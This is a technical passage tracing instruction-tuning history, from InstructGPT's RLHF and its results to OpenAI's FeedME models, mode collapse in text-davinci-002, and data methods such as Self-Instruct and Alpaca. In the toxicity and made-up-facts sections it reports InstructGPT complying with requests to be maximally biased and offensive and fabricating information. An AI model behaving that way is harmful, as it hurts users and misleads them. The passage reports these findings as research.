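$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the optimal probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the SFT model times $e^{r/\beta}$.

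Suppose one response has a reward 1 point above every alternative, and $\beta = 1$. Its weight is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72, relative to everything else. If the SFT model gave it a probability of 0.5, its new probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2.72}{0.5 \times 2.72 + 0.5} \approx 0.73.$$

If the response started at 0.001, the same calculation gives 0.0027. With the same reward lead, the first response gains 23 percentage points and the second gains less than a fifth of a percentage point. A response that started at zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

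SFT is useful before RLHF because RLHF reinforces responses the model already produces. If a model mostly answers a request for a story with more requests for stories, a modest reward for writing one will have little effect. Training on demonstrations first makes the right kind of response common, and the reward can then favour the better versions.

Setting $\beta = 1$ makes the arithmetic easy, but InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that value, a lead of 1 point multiplies a response's relative weight by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The exact optimum would then give nearly all the probability to the better response even if it started at 0.001. But PPO can only reward responses that the model writes. With eight attempts per prompt, a response with a probability of 0.001 would initially appear for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. This isn't a strict barrier, because what the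 model learns on one prompt can carry over to others. Even so, the starting model probably influenced InstructGPT more by determining which responses were tried than through the penalty for departing from it.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers training on rewards learned from people and on rewards from a program that checks answers.

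### Which outputs labelers preferred

On customers' prompts, ratings rose consistently from GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then to SFT and then to PPO. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers competed to write the few-shot prompt, each spending an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow the instruction placed after it. They picked the winner by reward-model score. This prompt cut the largest InstructGPT model's win rate over GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. Labelers even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model did what customers asked more reliably, though it hadn't learned more about the world.

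This result probably did not depend on a particular group of labelers or style of prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that a second group of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which read less like instructions and more like documents to continue. When labelers checked the outputs for specific faults, they found that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

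InstructGPT also followed some instructions unlike those in its training data, which was at least 96% English and contained little code. It wrote the French story about the time-travelling frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do. Given the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English. The researchers didn't measure how often InstructGPT could follow such instructions. The examples compare it only with GPT-3, so they can't show whether the ability came from the demonstrations or from the reward.

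InstructGPT's mistakes sometimes reflected how labelers had judged answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating, and did worse when an instruction had several constraints.

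### Made-up facts and harmful requests

On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement also gives figures for the SFT models, which suggest that this improvement may not be due to the human rankings. The figures below combine models of all sizes, and the announcement's figure for InstructGPT is somewhat lower than the paper's.

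| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The SFT models made up information less than half as often as InstructGPT, possibly because they learned from very short demonstrations, and a short answer offers fewer chances to make things up. In the shopping list example, the labeler named only ingredients, while InstructGPT added quantities that were not in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. A reader might find InstructGPT's list more useful, and it might well win a comparison.

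On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, SFT did not improve GPT-3's score, while InstructGPT nearly doubled it. Reinforcement learning thus appears to have improved one measure of truthfulness and worsened another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) later traced false answers more broadly to standard training and evaluation, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

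InstructGPT's effect on toxicity depended on the instructions it was given. When instructed to write respectfully, it produced outputs about 25% less toxic than GPT-3's, but without that instruction there was no clear difference. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 for toxicity, against 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for SFT. InstructGPT's compliance with harmful instructions fits its training, in which labelers rewarded helpfulness above harmlessness.

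### Losses on public benchmarks and their repair

PPO made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tasks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The following scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
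| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining term, recovered most of the performance that plain PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labelers liked its outputs about as much as those of plain PPO. The term helped little on DROP without solved examples, but with them it raised the score from 27.8 to 33.3, close to GPT-3's 35.3.

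Training on pretraining text was a better remedy than a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model nearer to its starting point. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers increased $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and measured the penalty from GPT-3 itself. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover.

The table also shows that some of the losses came before reinforcement learning. On DROP, the SFT model had already lost most of what the PPO model lost. But the SFT model matched GPT-3 when the prompt included solved examples, so finetuning on demonstrations had not removed the underlying skill.

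### The comparison with FLAN and T0 data

To compare training data rather than base models, Ouyang and colleagues finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on Google's FLAN collection and on a version of BigScience's T0 collection. FLAN has about 1.2 million examples and T0 has 96 million, so they cut T0 to about a million. They saved several versions of each model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score on customers' prompts.

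Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt, and lower than the SFT baseline, which was trained on labelers' demonstrations. When labelers compared each model with the SFT baseline, they preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, FLAN 29.8% and T0 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time.

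InstructGPT differed from FLAN in both its training data and its objective, which added a learned reward to imitation. Comparisons with the SFT baseline help to separate the two effects. Labelers preferred SFT to FLAN roughly 70% of the time, and since both models learned by imitation, they differed mainly in their data. InstructGPT and SFT used data from the same project and differed mainly in the objective, and labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. So replacing public datasets with demonstrations written for the purpose made about as much difference as adding RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which understates the gap, since each won less than 30% of its comparisons with SFT.

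The two sets of win rates also can't be converted into each other. InstructGPT beats SFT 73% of the time and FLAN loses to SFT 70% of the time, so under the formula that turns reward gaps into preferences, InstructGPT should beat FLAN in about 87% of direct comparisons. Labelers preferred it in only 78%. People's choices evidently depend on which two answers they see side by side as well as on an underlying score for each.

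Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for FLAN's and T0's poor results. One is that their training tasks were easy to score, while customers' requests were mostly open-ended. The other is that it is hard for public datasets to cover the variety of real users' requests.

Both explanations are plausible, but the test favoured OpenAI's data. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, as did most of the prompts in the reward-model data and all of those in the PPO data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they ran a second test on prompts written for GPT-3, but they reported no equivalent test for FLAN and T0. Choosing the FLAN and T0 models by reward-model score would have helped them a little, but it couldn't supply kinds of tasks that their training data lacked. The experiment shows that the public collections suited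 OpenAI's customers poorly, but not that imitation is a weak way to teach instruction following, since the SFT baseline also learned by imitation.

### What demonstrations and judgements each contributed

InstructGPT became the standard example of RLHF, but the project depended on earlier models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions using demonstrations alone. By January 2021, months before FLAN, these models worked well enough for customers to send them tens of thousands of requests. In the later experiments, the SFT model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, already followed instructions before reinforcement learning began, and it beat GPT-3 with the best prompt the researchers could find.

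The SFT baseline is nevertheless not a clean example of training without human feedback, because Ouyang and colleagues chose it using the reward model, which had learned from people's judgements of model outputs. They chose the FLAN and T0 models and GPT-3's few-shot prompt in the same way, so only plain GPT-3 was free of this influence. The influence was probably small, since the reward model helped to choose among five learning rates and several lengths of training for the largest SFT model, while PPO used its scores on 256,000 responses. But the baseline does not strictly meet even the weaker definition of "without human feedback". The early models may be a better example, since Ouyang and colleagues say only that they were trained by supervised learning on part of the demonstration data.

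InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT baseline is also an imperfect measure of what RLHF added. PPO started from a different SFT model, which the researchers had trained for two epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. RLHF also used human rankings for 33,000 further prompts. Customers had written only 11% of the SFT prompts but all of the PPO prompts, and the test used customers' prompts, so some of the gain may have come from training on requests more like those in the test.

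A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained on more demonstrations of how to answer customers' requests, for the same labelling budget. OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that it had not made this comparison for summaries because of the cost, and Ouyang and colleagues did not make it for InstructGPT either. They also did not report results for a model trained with PPO directly from GPT-3, without demonstrations. Their experiments therefore show that people preferred the outputs of models trained on demonstrations and then with RLHF, but not that RLHF was necessary for following instructions, or that it would have been enough without the demonstrations.

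In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models it served to customers were trained on the same human feedback data as these models, but with a "slightly different training method" that it would describe later.

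## 2022: text-davinci-002, a model wrongly taken for an RLHF model

The footnote mattered because researchers outside OpenAI mostly worked with the models available through its API, a paid interface for sending prompts. One of these was text-davinci-002, which the directory Find AI List dates to March 2022. Researchers treated it as an example of RLHF for months, although OpenAI had finetuned it without reinforcement learning.

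### Why readers assumed RLHF

In the main text of its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI named RLHF as its core technique for training InstructGPT models and wrote that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on the API. A reader would conclude from these two statements that the default models were trained with RLHF, and only the footnote suggested otherwise.

The trade press drew that conclusion at once. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT as the new default and RLHF as the method used to train it. In November, even Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, was still referring readers to the announcement and the InstructGPT paper for an explanation of how OpenAI had developed the default models (Scale AI, 2022).

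### The behaviour that RLHF seemed to explain

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as janus, collects examples of odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus worked, dates the post to 8 November 2022.

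When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there was no single answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. It used the same template when asked whether AIs are real. The GPT-3 base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Changing the prompt could change the top choice, but its probability was usually between 10% and 70%. When the prompt presented the number as a roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

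Some people suggested to janus that the model was behaving as if someone had turned down the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If so, turning it up should have restored the variety, but at a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the template until they broke down into nonsense. Editing an answer halfway through often had little lasting effect either. After janus inserted a clause about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model ended with the same sentence as before, word for word.

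At first janus suspected that the model had overfitted to a stock reply for controversial questions. But the model behaved similarly on a comic story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, where the narrator kept leaving almost as soon as the story began. OpenAI's labelers had probably seen few such stories, so reinforcement learning looked like a better explanation. A reward favours the highest-scoring response and gives a model no reason to keep other plausible ones. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had also told janus of a precedent at OpenAI, where a team over-optimised a model against a reward for positive sentiment and its completions ended up at wedding parties whatever the prompt.

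Later in November, after several well-placed people had told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). By then janus had been discussing the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected. RLHF seemed to explain the behaviour so well that janus had become more confident the model was trained with it. This reasoning was circular, because janus took the narrow outputs as evidence of RLHF and then used RLHF to explain them. The observations were still valid, but they needed another explanation.

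### FeedME

OpenAI soon named the method FeedME in its *Model index for researchers*, a web page that it later took down. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites the index and expands the name as "Feedback Made Easy". Under FeedME, OpenAI finetuned a model on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index listed reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022.

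| API name | Starting point | Method |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | Pretraining (the GPT-3 base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Training on text and code (the GPT-3.5 base model) |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | An "improvement" on text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

Some articles from 2022 shorten text-davinci-002 to *davinci-002*, which is also the name of a later OpenAI base model with no instruction training.

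The early comparisons had a second problem. Most of janus's charts compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, which the table shows was not its base model. Some of the differences could therefore have come from the change of base model rather than from post-training of any kind.

### What filtering does to a model

The ratings in FeedME work as a filter on the samples that SFT then imitates, and it is possible to calculate how far an ideal filter moves a model. Take one prompt, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes response $y$. Let $A$ be the set of responses that labelers would rate 7, and let $p$ be the share of the model's responses that fall in $A$. A model that imitated the surviving samples perfectly would have the distribution

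$$f(y) = \begin{cases} q(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is in } A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $p$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is then

$$\text{KL}(f \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y \in A} f(y) \log \frac{q(y)/p}{q(y)} = \sum_{y \in A} f(y) \log \frac{1}{p} = \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. It is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, if 20% of samples pass, 3.00 if 5% pass, and 4.61 if 1% pass. Running the same filter again would change nothing, because every response from the ideal filtered model already passes.

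Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers to the question about bugs, and labelers rate two of them 7. The ideal filtered model gives each of those two answers half the time and never gives the other eight. Human judgement has narrowed the model's outputs without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Filtering is also closer to RLHF than their different loss functions suggest. Suppose a reward model gave 1 to every response that labelers would rate 7 and 0 to everything else. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, the optimal model would almost never produce a response that scored 0, so it would be almost exactly $f$. In practice, a reward model gives graded scores, whereas a filter treats all passing responses alike.

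Filtering does not easily explain the preference for 97. Labelers had little reason to rate one random number above another, and if every number passes the filter at the same rate, the numbers' relative probabilities stay the same. The preference could have come from repeated training on a few examples, or from the models that generated the samples.

### Traits inherited from earlier models

A LessWrong user asked Jan Leike which models had written the samples for FeedME. According to the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", probably with very few from base models. He did not specify whether OpenAI had trained those earlier models with demonstrations alone, FeedME, RLHF or some combination.

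If one of the models that wrote the samples was an RLHF model that already favoured 97, text-davinci-002 could have learned the preference by imitation. RLHF would then be the original cause of the preference, although text-davinci-002 itself had no reinforcement learning. The distance of $\log(1/p)$ is also measured from the models that wrote the samples, not from code-davinci-002, so finetuning could have moved text-davinci-002 much further from its own base model than the pass rate implies.

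*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, argues against the idea that text-davinci-002 inherited mode collapse from an RLHF model's samples. Conjecture reran janus's prompt on text-davinci-003 and found no collapse to 97, which it took as a sign that samples from RLHF models do not generally show mode collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so it is unlikely to have written any of that model's training samples. An earlier RLHF model could have behaved differently.

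### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Once OpenAI had released both a FeedME model and an RLHF model, researchers could compare them. Conjecture tested four random-number prompts and found that the base model's outputs were not consistently the most varied. The base model davinci also showed the behaviour in the lawyer story, with a character leaving within a few lines in six of ten completions, though the temperature was set to 0.3, which reduces variety. Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might preserve variety better than SFT, which usually has no such penalty. That is possible, but a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's would not guarantee it.

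A commenter who had written a lot of poetry with the models disagreed. In one session of several hours, text-davinci-003 produced no usable Japanese waka, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms without trouble. The commenter also argued that the spread of probability over a single number was the wrong measure, because a model can have many options for each next word and still end every story the same way, as with the wedding parties. The poetry comparison is one user's impression, but the objection to the measure is sound. Later experiments on models with known training data give better evidence on diversity.

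Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 on practical tasks. When summarising the opening paragraphs of 60 Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, against 23 for text-davinci-002, and the shortest had 32. It was also much better at writing rhyming verse.

Scale AI then had both models label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was ahead by more than 30%. Scale AI had a commercial interest in the result, since it provided the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the comparison on a product it was selling.

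Academic comparisons also gave mixed results:

- Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked for summaries that met a specific request, such as a timeline of one man's experiences. Annotators ranked the summaries, and on the resulting scale of 1 to 5 text-davinci-003 scored 3.24 for overall quality and text-davinci-002 scored 2.34. The shares of factually consistent summaries were closer, at 71% and 64%. Annotators' overall rankings depended more on missing information than on irrelevant information, which may have favoured the wordier model.
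- Ye and colleagues tested nine language-understanding tasks and found the two models about equal on most of them. On sentiment towards particular features of laptops, for example, text-davinci-002 led by 86.4% to 83.8% without solved examples and trailed by 85.4% to 85.9% with three. They concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like without adding much understanding of a task. However, they tested text-davinci-003 on whole datasets and text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items from each.

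None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned in its index that even models trained with the same method might have used different data, because the company generally used the best datasets it had at the time. Eight months of new data could explain some of the improvement in rhyme or in classification without examples. OpenAI also didn't publish enough to show whether text-davinci-003 started from text-davinci-002 or from the base model they shared.

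The comparisons show that text-davinci-002 already followed instructions well. Some regular API users thought the step from davinci to text-davinci-002 was larger than the next step, to text-davinci-003.

### The dispute over disclosure

In 2025, some LessWrong users were still accusing OpenAI of lying about its research. They pointed out that it had presented RLHF as the method behind its default models and did not correct that impression for most of 2022. One of them challenged the others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the index appeared.

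OpenAI's defenders replied that it had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The announcement came out about two months before text-davinci-002, and its footnote disclosed a different method. Individual OpenAI researchers also answered questions about the training, although critics objected that Leike's answers came only after the index. The word "similar" in the footnote also has some basis, since both methods used the same human feedback data and a filter can have nearly the same ideal result as a pass-or-fail reward.

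The announcement was misleading, though the footnote makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied. OpenAI called RLHF its core technique in the main text and described some models' training method as "slightly different" in the footnote. Readers could not have learned from this that those models were trained without reinforcement learning.

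## From December 2022: training examples written by language models

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on responses that earlier models had written, but it paid people to pick out the good ones. In December 2022, two research groups let a language model write almost an entire instruction-tuning dataset, and nobody rated the responses before training. One group used a base model, while the other used text-davinci-002. Because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 using human ratings, the second group's dataset depended indirectly on human feedback, even though the group collected none.

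### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used the base version of GPT-3 to write training examples, then finetuned the same model on them. The base model rarely follows an instruction given alone, but it can continue a document in which every instruction is answered. A few-shot prompt containing several instructions with correct answers therefore leads it to write more examples of the same kind. Finetuning on these examples teaches it to answer when the prompt contains only an instruction.

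The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one solved example. These formed the starting pool.
2. A program put eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. Six of the eight came from people and two from GPT-3's earlier output.
3. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or something else, using 31 of the original instructions as examples.
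4. GPT-3 wrote an input and then an output for most tasks. For classification it wrote the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise it favoured one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
5. A program removed instructions that overlapped heavily with existing ones or mentioned things like images, and examples with obvious faults, such as an output that repeated the input. The remaining tasks joined the pool, and the loop started again.
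6. The researchers finetuned the same GPT-3 model on the resulting data for two epochs.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. In 54% of the examples, every part was correct. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty examples were still useful because most were partly correct or at least in the right format. Kung and Peng's experiments with deliberately wrong answers are consistent with this.

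On the unseen tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, finetuning raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 40.8, and GPT-3 finetuned on a sample of the T0 data scored 37.9. Part of the 33-point gain came from learning when to stop rather than how to do the tasks. Untuned GPT-3 often kept writing after it had answered, and ROUGE-L penalises surplus text. This helps explain why it scored far below an untuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which is much smaller but scored 25.7.

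The researchers also wrote 252 instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming, and themselves judged the models' responses. If responses with minor flaws count as successes, the finetuned GPT-3 came within 5 percentage points of text-davinci-001. The newer text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better. Wang and colleagues describe text-davinci-001 as a model finetuned on human demonstrations, but OpenAI's index lists its method as FeedME, which uses some human feedback without reinforcement learning.

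Self-Instruct meets the weaker definition of "without human feedback" and comes close to the stronger one. People wrote only 175 of the answers, and GPT-3 had no earlier post-training that could have introduced other human judgements.

Adding more data of the same kind had little effect beyond about 16,000 instructions. But when a better model, text-davinci-003, rewrote the outputs for the same instructions, GPT-3 finetuned on them did 10% better in the human evaluation. Text-davinci-003 had itself been trained on human judgements, so the improved data depended on them indirectly.

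### Unnatural Instructions

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started with only 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, split into five sets of three. They showed text-davinci-002 one set at a time, and it wrote a fourth task with an input and any constraints on the answer. It then wrote the output in a separate step. They sampled the tasks randomly for variety, but had the model always choose the most probable next token when writing outputs, to make them more accurate. This produced 68,478 examples. A language model then reworded the instructions, which brought the total to 240,670.

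The researchers compared this data with human-made data by finetuning copies of the same 11-billion-parameter T5 model. In the table below, BIG-bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks and LMentry tests basic language skills.

| Finetuning data | Super-NaturalInstructions | BIG-bench Hard, original format | BIG-bench Hard, as questions | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 10.2 | 29.7 | 34.6 |
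| 64,000 model-written examples | 51.9 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| 240,670 examples, including rewordings | 49.3 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 50.7 |

Models trained on the model-written data did as well as or better than those trained on the human-made data, or nearly so, except on the test that shared a format with the human-made data. Most of the improvement on BIG-bench Hard came from handling an unfamiliar format, since the scores were almost equal when the tasks had clear instructions. Honovich and colleagues estimated that each generated example cost two cents or less, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one.

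They also tested whether the model writing the examples needed instruction training, by finetuning T5 on sets of 2,000 examples written by different models. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything and 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 answered them. When GPT-3 wrote the answers too, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3's answers often began correctly and then became repetitive.

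Self-Instruct had also relied on GPT-3's answers but still worked, probably because of its prompt. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples of other tasks before asking for an answer, and then filtered out faulty results. Honovich and colleagues gave it only the task and the word "Output:". The collapse therefore shows that a base model answers badly without examples, not that it can't write training data.

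### Alpaca and its teacher

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the Self-Instruct procedure with a stronger model, text-davinci-003. Given the 175 original tasks, the model wrote 52,000 new instructions and answered them for less than $500. The Stanford researchers then finetuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, on this data. Finetuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

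The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that this test was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca made up facts more readily than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Both models tended to give short answers.

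Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the two models are the student and the teacher. Alpaca's own training used only imitation, with no human judgements and no reward. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and a student can absorb the effects of that reward without ever seeing a score. Suppose the teacher gives response $y$ to a prompt with probability $T(y)$, and the student gives it with probability $p_\theta(y)$. The student's average SFT loss on the teacher's responses is

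$$-\sum_y T(y)\log p_\theta(y) = H(T) + \text{KL}(T \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's responses are and doesn't depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If RLHF has brought the teacher to the optimum derived for InstructGPT, those probabilities reflect the reward learned from human rankings, and the student learns to imitate that reward's effects. Alpaca was trained on only one response per instruction, so it could only approximate the teacher's probabilities. Even so, it isn't evidence that a model could behave the same way if nobody had ever collected human feedback.

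### Writing instructions for existing text

One way to avoid such a teacher is to use text that people have already written as the responses. For example, a web page about pruning roses would be a good answer to the question of how to prune them. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the requests that such texts would answer.

The researchers began with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, choosing English answers that people had ranked highest. They finetuned one copy of LLaMA on the pairs in reverse, so that it predicted an instruction from an answer, and used it to write instructions for 502,000 passages from the web. They finetuned another copy in the normal direction and used it to rate each new pair from 1 to 5. They then finetuned LLaMA again on the original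 pairs and the best new ones, used the improved model to repeat the rating, and trained the final model, Humpback, on the new selection of 41,821 pairs.

Selection was essential, because unselected pairs did not improve the model no matter how many were added. Used alone, the selected web pairs did no better than the Open Assistant pairs. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, probably because the Open Assistant pairs taught the style of an assistant and the web pairs covered more subjects.

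On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons. The 33-billion-parameter version won 79.8%, while an Open Assistant model of the same size, trained with RLHF on 161,000 human annotations, won 66.5%. Humpback's training answers were longer than the original ones, which may have helped it with a judge that favours longer answers, but Li and colleagues found that human raters' preferences were roughly consistent with GPT-4's. Among models trained on a stronger model's outputs, Vicuna 33B, which learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT, won 89.0%, and airoboros 65B won 73.9%.

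Humpback relied on thousands of human-written answers, human rankings to choose among them, and a very large amount of web text. But those rankings were of answers by Open Assistant's human contributors, so Humpback meets the weaker definition of "without human feedback". *FineInstructions* (2026) extends the use of near-exact excerpts from existing documents to pretraining scale.

### Guiding a base model with written principles

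In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that models such as Alpaca and Vicuna depend indirectly on the human supervision used to train their teacher models. They instead gave a base model written rules for producing its own training responses. They built their model, Dromedary, from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in four stages.

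First, LLaMA wrote instructions using the 175 Self-Instruct tasks and 20 additional prompts about questions that a language model can't easily answer, such as those that require current information. It then answered these instructions, each preceded by a long text containing 16 principles and five worked examples. In the examples, the assistant notes the relevant principles before it replies. When a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, for instance, the assistant notes the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, then explains that it can't know.

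Third, the researchers finetuned the original LLaMA on the instructions and final answers, without the principles, examples and notes. The finetuned model learned to answer in this way without the long text, and did better on the researchers' benchmarks than LLaMA had with it. But its answers were often too brief, so in the fourth stage the researchers prompted it to write at length and finetuned LLaMA on those answers.

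People wrote fewer than 300 lines for the whole process. On TruthfulQA, 61% of Dromedary's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 53% for LLaMA and 59% for text-davinci-003. Vicuna reached 84% with only 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated Dromedary's responses above those of text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but below those of ChatGPT and Vicuna. For that test, Sun and colleagues put two sample conversations in Dromedary's prompt. They left human evaluation to future work.

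Dromedary comes closest to the stronger definition of "without human feedback", although ChatGPT may have influenced it through the people who wrote the examples. The sample answer about the president begins "As an AI language model" and gives September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff. Both details match ChatGPT's disclaimer from that period.

The methods differ mainly in who wrote the responses and how those writers had been trained:

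| Method | Writer of the responses | New or selected human examples | Human judgements of model outputs behind the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Base GPT-3 | 175 tasks | None |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 15 tasks | Ratings used as a filter |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | The 175 Self-Instruct tasks | Rankings used to train a reward model |
| Instruction backtranslation | Mostly authors of web pages | 3,200 pairs | None |
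| Principle-Driven Self-Alignment | LLaMA | 195 prompts, 16 principles, 5 worked examples | None |

### The criticism that imitation copies style

By spring 2023, the apparent success of Alpaca and Vicuna had led some people to think that anyone could cheaply reproduce ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by finetuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

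About 70 crowd workers compared the responses blind and rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects showed no improvement over the base models, and sometimes a decline. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

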